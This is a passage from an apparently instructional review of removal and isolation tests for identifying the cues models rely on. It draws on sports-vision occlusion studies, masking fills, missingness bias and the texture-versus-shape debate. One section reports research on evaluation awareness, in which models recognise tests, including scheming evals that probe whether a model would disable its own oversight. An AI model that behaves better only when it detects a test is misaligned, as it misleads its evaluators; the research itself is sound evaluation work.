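| Removal effect of *a* and *b* together | 1 | 1 |

The values for *b* are the same as for *a*. When either cue is enough, hiding one at a time doesn't change the score, so an experimenter may conclude that the model uses neither. Hiding both lowers the score from 1 to 0. The model may therefore still use a cue whose removal effect is zero, so experimenters also need to hide cues in pairs or larger groups.

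Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones shows how the cues combine. If the joint effect is larger than the sum, the cues can stand in for each other. If it is smaller, as in the right-hand column, where the separate effects add up to 2, each cue depends on the other. (A later section shows what Shapley values and gradients make of the same example.)

Testing every pair soon takes a lot of computation. The 169 squares of the coarse grid described earlier form 14,196 pairs. Parts with a small removal effect and a large isolation effect are good candidates to test first, because that combination suggests a substitute elsewhere in the input.

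A model may use a part that scores zero on both measures. If a model needs either *a* and *b* together or *c* and *d* together, hiding *a* has no effect because *c* and *d* remain, and showing *a* alone is not enough. Hiding *a* along with *c* or *d* reveals its role, because neither pair is then complete.

No combination of hiding and showing cues can distinguish a model that always draws on both from one that uses *a* and turns to *b* only when *a* is missing. The second model's score is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*, which equals *a* + *b* − *ab*, the same as the first model's. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to make the cues disagree and see which one the answer follows.

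### Badminton players reduced to points of light

In sports research, Abernethy and Russell found that masking the lower body made no difference, which left open whether the legs carried any information. *Expertise and attunement to kinematic constraints* (Abernethy, Zawi and Jackson, 2008) tested this by showing the legs alone.

This experiment used point-light displays, which reduce a moving person to dots. The 26 white dots on a black background marked the player's head and joints, the racket and the shuttle. The 12 experts and 12 recreational players had also taken part in Abernethy and Zawi's study, and the strokes came from the 1987 film. Participants had to say whether each stroke was a smash going long or a drop shot falling short, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

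Reducing the whole player to dots did not shrink the experts' lead, which averaged 12.6 percentage points on film and 13.2 with dots. The dots show no faces, muscles or clothing, so the lead must have come mainly from how the experts read movement.

Abernethy and colleagues then showed the shuttle with just one part of the player. These are the earliest cut-offs at which each group beat chance:

| Visible with the shuttle | Experts | Recreational players |
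|---|---|---|
| Racket | At contact | At contact |
| Arm holding the racket | At contact | At contact |
| Rest of the upper body | 167 ms before contact | 167 ms before contact |
| Lower body | 167 ms before contact | 83 ms after contact |

By 83 ms after contact, the shuttle's own flight is visible, so the recreational players show no sign of having used the legs. The experts could predict from the legs alone before the racket or arm had made its main movement. (The paper is inconsistent about the recreational players' results for the racket and the arm. Its graphs mark both as better than chance at contact, while its discussion says that neither was.)

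A further experiment added the parts back one at a time. The last step, from a player without legs to a complete one, gives the removal effect of the lower body. At 167 ms before contact, experts predicted better with the legs than without them, while recreational players did not. The legs therefore had both a removal effect and an isolation effect for these experts, whereas the removal effect in 1987 was zero. Abernethy and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger players and a more direct method. Details in the film that the dots leave out might also have made up for the missing legs.

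The recreational players' use of the racket looks more like the case where both cues are needed. When they saw only the racket, their predictions did not improve significantly in the last 83 ms before contact, when it moves most. Seeing the arm as well improved their predictions at contact, although the arm had not helped them significantly during its own main movement. Experts did not measurably improve when the arm was shown with the racket.

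These comparisons used one-sided tests on groups of 12. None of the gains from an added part would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eight comparisons in the adding-back experiment. The experts' success with the legs alone is stronger evidence.

The useful cues also depended on what players had to predict. Abernethy and Zawi report that experts could judge direction from the racket alone or the lower body alone, while recreational players could use the same movements only when they also saw the parts of the body linked to them. Both groups could judge depth from the rest of the upper body, but neither could judge direction from it. A list of cues for "reading a badminton stroke" would therefore be misleading unless it specified what players were predicting.

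### A goalkeeper who sees only the hips

Causer, Smeeton and Williams (2017), in *Expertise differences in anticipatory judgements during a temporally and spatially occluded task*, took isolation further by digitally removing all of the kicker except the hip region from film of penalty kicks. They filled the space with the background and left the ball in place. Twelve professional or semi-professional goalkeepers and 12 recreational ones watched 48 penalties, with the film stopping 160 ms before the kick, 80 ms before it or at contact. The goalkeepers had to predict which of the four corners of the goal the ball would go to, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

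Averaged over both groups and all cut-offs, goalkeepers named the correct corner 63 per cent of the time when they saw the whole kicker and 52 per cent when they saw only the hips. At contact, the skilled group was 6 percentage points less accurate with only the hips visible, which was not a significant difference, and the less skilled group was 19 points less accurate. The skilled goalkeepers did better than chance with the hips alone at every cut-off.

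At 160 ms before contact, less skilled goalkeepers who saw only the hips could predict neither the side nor the height of the shot. Skilled goalkeepers could predict both, but hiding everything except the hips lowered their accuracy on height by 16 points, twice the drop in the less skilled group. Causer and colleagues conclude that the hips can support accurate predictions of side, but that predicting height requires information from elsewhere.

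This is an isolation effect, so it shows that skilled goalkeepers can use the kicker's hips, not that they normally do. Causer and colleagues make the same point, noting that experts can turn to other sources when their main one is missing. They also describe an earlier experiment of theirs, closer to a removal test, in which goalkeepers' accuracy fell when kickers wore patterned kits that disguised the line of the hips. Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence that goalkeepers rely on the hips than either is alone.

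The display that isolated the hips also showed the ball, so goalkeepers could have judged how the hips moved relative to it. The shuttle provides the same kind of reference in the point-light displays. An isolation effect must therefore be attributed to everything left visible, including items that the experimenter kept only as a reference.

Jackson and Mogan (2007), in *Advance visual information, awareness and anticipation skill*, showed tennis serves to 13 skilled, 13 recreational and 11 novice players under five spatial occlusion conditions. They found that skilled players relied on the ball toss and the arm and racket region to anticipate serves. Skilled players did no better than chance when the toss was hidden, but they still beat chance when the server's entire lower body was hidden. Hiding the arm and racket hurt performance less than hiding the toss.

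Skilled players could also predict the serve's direction when they saw only the toss and the server's head. *Sensitivity to fine-grained and coarse visual information* (Jackson, Abernethy and Wernhart, 2009) suggests that players may learn more from the ball's position relative to the head than from the ball or the head alone. An experimenter could test this by showing the toss without the head and the head without the toss.

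Jackson and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which skilled cricket batsmen facing a spin bowler could identify the type of ball from the bowling hand alone. Against a swing bowler, no single feature was enough, but some combinations were. If the researchers had shown only single features, they might have concluded that nothing in the swing bowler's action revealed the type of ball.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the smallest sufficient input

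Researchers who study text use the same two measurements under other names. In 2020, DeYoung and co-workers released ERASER, a collection of language tasks in which people had marked the passages that justify each answer. A passage offered as the reason for an answer is called a rationale. To test whether a model's prediction depended on one, they used the probability of the class that the model chose for the full text:

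comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the rationale)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(rationale alone)

Comprehensiveness is the removal effect of the rationale. Sufficiency is the full score minus the isolation effect, so a low value means the rationale is nearly enough by itself to produce the full score. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being "negative". The probability falls to 0.35 without the phrase "a complete waste of time" and is 0.82 with that phrase alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08.

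Redundant cues affect these scores, as they affect any removal test. When either of two cues is enough for the model's prediction, a rationale containing only one has a comprehensiveness of 0, and a rationale containing both has a comprehensiveness of 1. A low score can therefore mean that the rationale is wrong or incomplete.

Another approach is to search for a minimal sufficient input, a set of parts that preserves the answer and from which nothing more can go. A simple search works as follows:

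1. Record the model's answer to the full input.
2. Try deleting each remaining part, and find the deletion that lowers the score least.
3. Make that deletion permanent.
4. Repeat until any further deletion would change the answer or push the score below a chosen limit.

In 2018, Feng, Wallace and colleagues used a search of this kind on language models and found that the fragments left often made no sense to people. One model had to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When the question was cut down to "did", the model gave the same answer with more confidence.

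Carter and co-workers reported a similar result for images in 2021. Their classifiers remained confident on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when 95 per cent of each picture was masked and people could recognise nothing in the rest. A classifier trained on only the remaining pixels also did well on test images. The pixels therefore carried information about the classes, at least within CIFAR-10, and classifiers could use them as a cue even though people would not have expected this.

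Neither result shows that the model bases its answer to the full input on the fragment. A one-word question is also unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model's confidence in its answer hard to interpret. The search returns only one sufficient set, though there may be many. If either of two cues is enough, the search deletes one and keeps the other, and a tiny difference in score may decide which. Hiding the first set and searching again can find another.

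### Documents that state a fact more than once

Real documents often repeat facts. A report may give the same figure in a chart, in the text and in the summary. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much this matters for removal tests. In a sample of 154 questions about long documents, 19.5 per cent had a copy of a required fact outside the place the benchmark's makers had marked as evidence. For questions about financial reports, the share was about half.

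For the masking experiment, they selected 59 facts with copies and 98 controls that seemed to appear in only one place. Each model received six pages, and for facts with copies these always included one. Yuan and colleagues hid the marked evidence, then hid every copy they knew of as well. The table covers questions that each model had answered correctly with nothing hidden:

| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct, marked evidence hidden | Still correct, all known copies hidden | Controls still correct, marked evidence hidden |
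|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Depending on the model, 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers survived the first mask but not the second. Hiding only the marked evidence would not have shown that these answers depended on the fact. Random masks of the same area changed only 3.7 to 10.1 per cent of answers. There were few questions, and Yuan and colleagues chose facts that had copies, so the percentages do not apply to documents in general.

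Some answers persisted even after the second mask, partly because the value was still visible somewhere, such as in a figure or logo. Experimenters can remove only the copies they have found, and several controls for InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 also turned out to contain the fact in a second place.

Masking whole blocks of text instead of single lines made a modest difference in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. With all copies hidden, the share of answers that survived fell from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and from 30.8 to 23.1 per cent for InternVL3, a drop of two answers in each case. It did not change for the text model. Masking a larger unit is less likely to leave a trace of the fact, but it also hides more of the surrounding text, which makes it harder to attribute any change in the answer to the fact alone.

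Automatic searches for copies showed the same trade-off. Masking every block that contained the same number or phrase reduced survival to between 8 and 21 per cent, but only 27 per cent of the extra blocks were real copies. Having a model check each candidate first raised that share to 61 per cent and cut the masked area to a third, but survival rose to between 32 and 38 per cent because this method missed some copies.

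Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a masking test can seem to answer at once: whether the model needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact stated there, and which passage it read. Hiding one passage answers the first, and hiding every copy of the fact answers the second. Neither shows which passage the model read, for the same reason that hiding cues cannot distinguish a cue the model always uses from one it uses only when others are missing.

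### Which cues make a model recognise a test?

Language models can often tell a test from a real request, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Researchers want to know which cues models use to recognise tests, and removing suspected cues from the prompt is an obvious way to find out.

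Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, did this with six small open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Phi-3 Medium. They first used an attribution method on two of the models to find words and formatting that pushed the verdict towards "evaluation", such as multiple-choice markers and stiffly worded questions, or towards "deployment". Another language model then rewrote 200 prompts that the models had confidently identified as tests, replacing test-like wording with wording typical of real use.

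The rewriting changed the verdict for 48.2 per cent of prompts on average, ranging from 39.0 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 59.5 per cent for Phi-3 Mini. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that smaller models depend more on surface format. The averages fit this, at 54 per cent for the three models with fewer than 5 billion weights and 42.5 per cent for the three larger ones. But the list of suspect words came from the two Phi-3 models, which also had a higher average than the other four (about 54 per cent against 45.5), so part of the variation may reflect how well the list suited each model.

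Another limitation is that each edit replaced a sign of testing with a sign of real use, so either the removal or the addition could have altered the verdict. Separating the two effects would require one version that only deletes the test-like wording, one that only adds the deployment-like wording, and a control with equally extensive but neutral changes.

The control matters because rewriting alone can change a model's verdict. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to classify neutrally paraphrased prompts as tests or real use. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points. The drop was significant for 13 models, while accuracy rose for some others. The average drop is too small to explain all of Singh and Chaudhary's result, although the two studies used different prompts and measures.

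Another way to isolate a cue is to vary it independently of the features that normally accompany it. Tests usually come in a benchmark format and real requests in a casual one, so a model could tell them apart by format alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, therefore built a set of prompts with all four combinations of content and format, including real user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and test material in conversational form.

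Nayan and colleagues ran 5,733 of these prompts through a range of open models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary conversations to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models were right about more than 90 per cent of the tests in benchmark format but almost none of the real requests in that format, so they were evidently classifying by format.

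The best model reached only 0.622, but that does not show that all the models ignore context. The conversational tests are opening turns from a dialogue dataset, and an opening turn may contain nothing that marks it as a test, so a low score on those prompts could mean that no cue was available.

The 2025 forum post *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes what looks like a case of one cue being enough for a model to suspect a test. The scenarios tested whether a model would disable its own oversight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, rated them 90 to 98 per cent likely to be tests. An editing model then rewrote the features that Claude named as suspicious, such as references to monitoring tools, but the rating stayed in the same range after three to five rounds.

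However, the editor had instructions to preserve the conflict between the model's original goal and its later orders, because the scenario could not work as a test without it. Claude mentioned this conflict in 97 per cent of its explanations. In a reply to a reader, the author adds that when the editor was free to drop the conflict, Claude stopped classifying the scenario as a test. The conflict may have been enough for Claude to recognise the test, whatever else changed. Removing only the conflict would show whether the other features are also enough.

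All of these studies asked the model directly whether it was looking at a test. That question is a cue, and it was present in every condition, so the studies could not measure how much it contributed.

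## Choosing what replaces the hidden part

Masking a cue replaces it with something else, such as a black square or a blur. If the score then falls, the model may have relied on the cue, or the replacement itself may have lowered the score. The choice of replacement also determines what the experiment tests, as two studies of tennis players show.

### Absent, uninformative or misleading

In *Global information pickup underpins anticipation of tennis shot direction*, Huys, Cañal-Bruland and colleagues (2009) tested how well players could predict a tennis shot's direction from altered displays of the stroke. In one experiment they hid the arm and racket, the shoulders, the hips, the trunk or the legs. In another they neutralised these regions, which stayed visible but no longer moved differently for shots in different directions.

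Players made worse predictions whether the arm and racket were hidden or neutralised. For the trunk and legs, the study reports worse predictions only after neutralising, even though hiding a region changed the movement of the whole display more than neutralising it did. Perhaps players who can't see the legs turn to other parts of the body, while players who see uninformative legs still take them into account. Huys and colleagues conclude that players, especially skilled ones, use information from the whole body.

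In *The effect of local kinematic changes on anticipation judgements*, Cañal-Bruland, van Ginneken and colleagues (2011) replaced a region's movement with its movement in a stroke to the opposite side of the court. They also ended the display at four different points, the earliest 240 ms before contact. Skilled players made significantly worse predictions when the arms and racket moved as they would in a stroke to the opposite side.

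| Change to a region | What the region now offers | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding it | Nothing | Can players predict without it? |
| Neutralising it | Movement that fits every direction equally well | Do players use the differences in how it moves? |
| Swapping its movement | Evidence for the wrong direction | Does the prediction follow it? |

Experimenters who test models must also choose what replaces the hidden part. A black square is meant to remove the cue, an average to make it uninformative, and material from a different example to make it point to a different answer.

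### Flat colours, blur and averages

For images, all these replacements can use one formula, in which the mask is 1 for hidden pixels and 0 for the rest:

edited image = mask × fill + (1 − mask) × original image

Only the fill differs. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses seven fills, including black, white, blur and a shift in hue.

Filling the hidden region with black or grey takes little computation, since it needs no second model and only one extra run. It assumes that the network processes the colour as missing information, and there is no particular reason why it would. Suppose a classifier uses a dark tyre as a cue, and its score for "car" is 5 minus 4 times the brightness of one region, where black is 0 and white is 1. The score is 4.6 when that region contains a tyre of brightness 0.1. Painting the tyre white lowers the score to 1.0, a removal effect of 3.6. Painting it black raises the score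 to 5.0, so the removal effect is −0.4 and the tyre seems to count slightly against "car". A flat patch also adds edges and corners that were not in the photograph.

Blurring avoids the hard edges and takes almost as little compute, but it works only if the cue lies in fine detail. *IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, points out that blurring obscures information without eliminating it. If the score stays high under a blur, the cue may still be visible. *Hide and Seek* notes that blurring leaves much of the colour intact, whereas shifting the hue changes the colour but not the edges or texture. A hue shift is therefore better when the suspected cue is colour.

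For images, an average can mean the average colour of the dataset, which is another flat colour with the same problems. For other inputs, such as the positions of a penalty taker's joints, it means the typical value across many examples. This comes closest to neutralising the hidden part, and it takes little computation once the average is known. But it assumes that the average is a possible input that favours no answer. The average of a kick to the left and a kick to the right may resemble a kick down the middle, and a network that can answer "middle" might treat it as evidence for that answer.

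### Generated fills

An inpainting model fills a gap with content that suits the surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) applied this to Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square, filling the square with inpainted content instead of grey. The result can look like an ordinary photograph, so the classifier is less likely to react to the edit. This method requires a second model and extra computation for every mask, and any biases the inpainter has learned can affect the fill.

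The main assumption is that the inpainter leaves the cue out. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a photograph in which the mask covered three rose hips. Traces of the fruit remained at the edge of the mask, and the inpainter used them to paint the rose hips back in. Extending the mask by a few pixels made the inpainter produce background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped substantially. An experimenter who looked only at the score from the smaller mask could have concluded that the classifier did not need the rose hips.

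An inpainter can also add new evidence. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) steers the fill towards the classifier's second choice and checks whether the answer changes to match. It replaces at most half of each image, because with larger areas the inpainter often adds another object, which changes the answer whether or not the hidden pixels mattered.

### Drawing replacements from the data

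Instead of choosing one fill, the experimenter can try many and average the model's scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out three meanings of an "absent" part:

- **Fixed reference:** the part takes one set value, such as black.
- **Marginal draws:** the part takes values from random examples, whatever the rest of the input contains.
- **Conditional draws:** the part takes values from examples that match the visible rest of the input.

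Marginal and conditional draws are guaranteed to agree only if the parts of the input are statistically independent. The parts of a photograph rarely are, so the two kinds of draw can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model relies on a cue.

Imagine a collection in which half the photographs show a meadow and half a beach. The animal is a cow in 90 per cent of the meadows and 10 per cent of the beaches, and otherwise a camel. A classifier gives "cow" a score of 1 for any meadow and 0 for any beach, and ignores the animal completely. The experimenter takes a photograph of a cow in a meadow, replaces the background, and has decided beforehand to count an effect above 0.2 as reliance:

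| New background | Average score | Removal effect | Verdict on the meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws (50% meadows) | 0.5 | 0.5 | The classifier relies on it |
| Conditional draws, given a cow (90% meadows) | 0.9 | 0.1 | The classifier does not rely on it |
| A beach every time | 0.0 | 1.0 | The classifier relies on it |

Conditional draws miss the meadow, the only cue this classifier uses, because they restore it nine times out of ten when the cow is visible. They also give credit to the cow, which the classifier ignores. The score is 0.9 when the experimenter shows only the cow and draws the background to match, compared with 0.5 when everything is drawn at random. Conditional draws thus measure what the hidden part adds to what the rest of the picture implies. A good inpainter has the same weakness because it also fills the gap to match the rest of the picture.

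Marginal draws avoid this, but they can create odd combinations, such as half a cow against the sea, and each draw requires its own run. Conditional draws also require a model of which values go together, and any error in that model affects the result.

The remaining option is to take the replacement from a matched example that resembles the original except for the cue. The layer-by-layer swaps described earlier do this inside the network, using values from a cue-free copy. The method assumes that nothing else differs between the two examples, and finding or making good pairs can take a lot of work. Pasting may also leave seams or mismatched lighting.

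Replacing the hidden part with material that points to a different answer adds a cue as well as removing one, as with the land and water backgrounds in those swaps. A useful control is to paste in material from an example with the same answer, such as a different meadow. If that also lowers the score, the pasting itself may be causing some of the drop.

For text, the model can produce a natural-looking replacement by writing the passage again (a later section covers this resampling).

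### When the model reacts to the mask

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem missingness bias, a distortion caused by the way parts of the input are removed. They tested it by removing 16-by-16-pixel patches from photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labelled classes.

One of the networks Jain and colleagues tested, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. It needs a complete grid of pixels, so they had to black the patches out. With half the picture covered at random, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in black squares slightly resembles. The predictions changed quickly even when the least conspicuous patches were covered first, and once a quarter of the picture was covered, most new predictions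 had little to do with its subject.

A vision transformer allows cleaner removal. It turns each patch into a token that carries its position, and its attention layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore dropped the tokens of the hidden patches, so no replacement pixels could affect the output. Their transformer kept its original answer or gave a related one, even with large parts of the picture missing.

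That comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. The transformer still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than when they dropped the tokens, so both the network and the method made a difference. Dropping tokens is less precise for small cues, because the whole token must be removed even if the cue covers only a corner of its patch.

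The choice of fill can decide which parts of a picture look important. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, an attribution method that switches regions off in random combinations, with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would. Using the average colour or random colours instead of black did not remove the bias. Blurring reduced it, but people could still roughly tell what a completely blurred picture showed.

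### Retraining after removal

An earlier remedy was to train a new network on masked images, so that masks are no longer unusual. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour:

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on clean pictures | 76.68% |
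| Trained on clean pictures, tested on degraded ones | 0.5% |
| Trained and tested on degraded pictures | 63.53% |

The degraded pictures still held enough information for 63.53 per cent accuracy, so the unfamiliar input caused most of the drop to 0.5 per cent. Hooker and colleagues built a general test on this, called remove and retrain (ROAR). It deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and trains new networks on what is left.

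One objection to retraining is that it produces a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. High accuracy after retraining is weaker evidence that the original didn't use those pixels, because the new network may have learned to use a substitute that the original ignored. For example, the classifier that relies only on meadows would fail without them, but a network retrained without backgrounds would learn to recognise cows. *GANMEX* (2020) describes retraining as more an indicator of the key features in the dataset than a measure of one particular model. Like the partial-input baselines described earlier, retraining measures which cues are available.

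### Removing words from text

Deleting a word from a text is simple, but it also shortens the input and changes the grammar. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they trained as text classifiers. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and measured accuracy. Each method removed the same tokens, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the replacement.

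The two best methods were blocking the model's attention to the missing tokens and replacing them with a special mask token. On SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, deleting the tokens left RoBERTa up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocking attention did. Setting the tokens' internal values to zero left BERT up to 10.5 points less accurate on the same dataset than using the mask token did. Filling the gap with words suggested by a language model and averaging the predictions over them gave the most natural-looking text, but was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

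Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that the input is off-distribution. With the suggested words, accuracy could instead fall because the replacement is evidence for a different label. If "dull" fills the gap in "The film was ___", the sentence reads normally but now expresses an opinion that the original may not have had.

They also give a reason to worry about the mask token, although it did well in their comparison. Suppose someone trains a classifier on the sentiment of single words and then tests it by masking. Every masked input is the same lone mask token, which never appeared in that training, so its score depends largely on the classifier's starting weights and training settings. If "awful" scores 0.95 for "negative" and the mask token scores 0.50, the measured effect of removing the word is 0.45. With a different random start, the mask token might score 0.80, and the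 effect would be 0.15 even though "awful" still scores 0.95.

Their remedy is to add a masked copy of each text, with many of its tokens removed, to the original training data. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On masked texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between replacements.

Training with masked texts also changed the removal effects. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the most damaging deletions. These lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in the ordinary models and 31.6 points in the models trained with masked texts. Some of the larger effect in the ordinary models may therefore be a reaction to the masking. But the two sets of models could also rely on different words, so masked training can't show what an existing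 model relies on. It suits developers who can train a model with masks and then deploy that same model.

### Correcting a finished model's scores

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that the problem also affects a vision transformer trained to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, the model's answer changed from "tumour" to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking shifted the answers towards "healthy". Some of that shift would be reasonable where masks covered the tumour, but it persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

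To measure the bias, they compare how often the model chooses each class with and without masks, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Cífka and Liutkus applied to shortened texts. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 80 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If masking changed ten "healthy" answers to "tumour" and ten "tumour" answers to "healthy", the measured bias would be zero.

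Their correction leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only its output:

corrected scores = *W* × original scores + *b*

Fitting the correction means choosing the numbers in *W* and *b* so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the model's answer for the complete input as often as possible. Fitting a separate correction for each amount of masking works better. On medical images, texts and tables, this simple correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. Filling gaps with average values had inconsistent results.

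Some models have a built-in way to handle missing values, such as the vision transformer's ability to drop tokens. Sridhar and colleagues found that using one doesn't always reduce the bias. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, accepts inputs with gaps, but using this feature seemed to make the bias worse on two medical datasets.

The correction needs the model's scores, which some companies don't provide. It also learns to reproduce the original answer even when the mask hides the decisive evidence, so it could understate a real effect of removing that evidence. A study of reliance should therefore report the effects with and without the correction.

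### Do image classifiers rely on texture or shape?

A long-running dispute about image classifiers shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first removed texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. Convolutional networks (CNNs) were much worse than people at recognising these. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have failed because these images were unfamiliar.

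Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images in which shape and texture conflicted. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images from 16 categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among the answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 per cent of the time. The other three networks chose it between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent of the time. When they trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent, so the preference for texture comes at least partly from the training images.

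Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise several objections to this design. The borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. It also brings colours and small shapes with it. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

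Their own experiment weakens one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. It removes texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the tiles. These are the accuracies after each edit, as a share of the accuracy on the original pictures:

| Cue weakened | Edit | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, newer training recipe |
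|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Smoothing filter | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Overall shape | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Colour | Greyscale | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an object's parts, and are not inherently biased towards texture. In the same kind of test, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

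Both sets of results can be right, because a conflict shows which cue wins and suppression shows whether the network can still classify correctly without one. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so texture wins every conflict. An ordinary cat gets 5 points for "cat", or 2 with its texture removed, and none for any other class in either case. Suppressing texture therefore doesn't reduce accuracy. The margin over other classes would reveal the network's greater reliance on texture, since it falls from 5 to 2 without texture but only to 3 without shape.

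The edits in the suppression experiment also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that, with nearly the same filter settings, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18 per cent of the shape. Shuffling also creates a grid of new edges, and they acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the networks. The drop to 27.6 per cent shows that the standard ResNet-50 performs badly on shuffled tiles, but not that it relies more on local shape than on texture.

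Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both designs. Many of the conflict images are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose from their full list of classes, they named the shape in 4 per cent of these images and the texture in 21 per cent. Shape preference is a ratio, so it doesn't show how low these scores are. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same shape preference as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. Kim, Lee and colleagues also argue that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for fine-grained texture.

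Their alternative presents clean versions of each cue, with shapes from classes such as clocks and textures from classes such as strawberries. Each image scores 1 if the network ranks the right class first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, 1/3 if third, and so on. A network's texture preference is its average texture score divided by the sum of its average texture and shape scores. ResNet-50's was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

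This is closer to an isolation test, so it doesn't contradict the finding that networks tend to follow texture when the cues conflict. The figure of 0.49 also depends on the stimuli, which Kim and colleagues designed to make shape and texture about equally recognisable. The evidence supports the claim that the older networks tend to follow texture when style transfer sets it against shape, but not the broader claim that they need texture to recognise objects.

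### Checking that a result survives

No replacement is neutral for every model, so a single one is rarely enough. A practical procedure is:

1. Decide whether the cue should be absent, uninformative or misleading.
2. Choose at least two replacements with different weaknesses. Grey and a generated fill make a good pair, while black and grey share the same hard edges.
3. Apply each replacement to irrelevant areas of the same size as well, and subtract the average effect there.
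4. Inspect a random sample of the edited inputs, along with those that produced the largest effects. Look for traces of the cue, visible seams and new objects.
5. Show people only the filled area and ask them to identify the cue. If they can, the replacement has failed.
6. Report the effect for every replacement, and whether each one passes the limit set in advance.

The subtraction in step 3 can resolve an apparent disagreement between two replacements. Suppose hiding a logo lowers the probability of the right class by 0.40 with grey and by 0.06 with a generated fill. If the same edits on irrelevant areas lower it by 0.35 and 0.01, the logo's own effect is 0.05 with either replacement, and the grey patch itself caused most of the drop with grey.

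If the results still disagree, the edited pictures may show why. If a generated fill has painted the logo back in, the result isn't evidence against reliance, and the experimenter should widen the mask and rerun the test. If both edits look sound, the conclusion should name the replacement, for example "the classifier follows the logo when it is swapped for another brand's, but loses little when it is missing".

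## Removing a step from written reasoning

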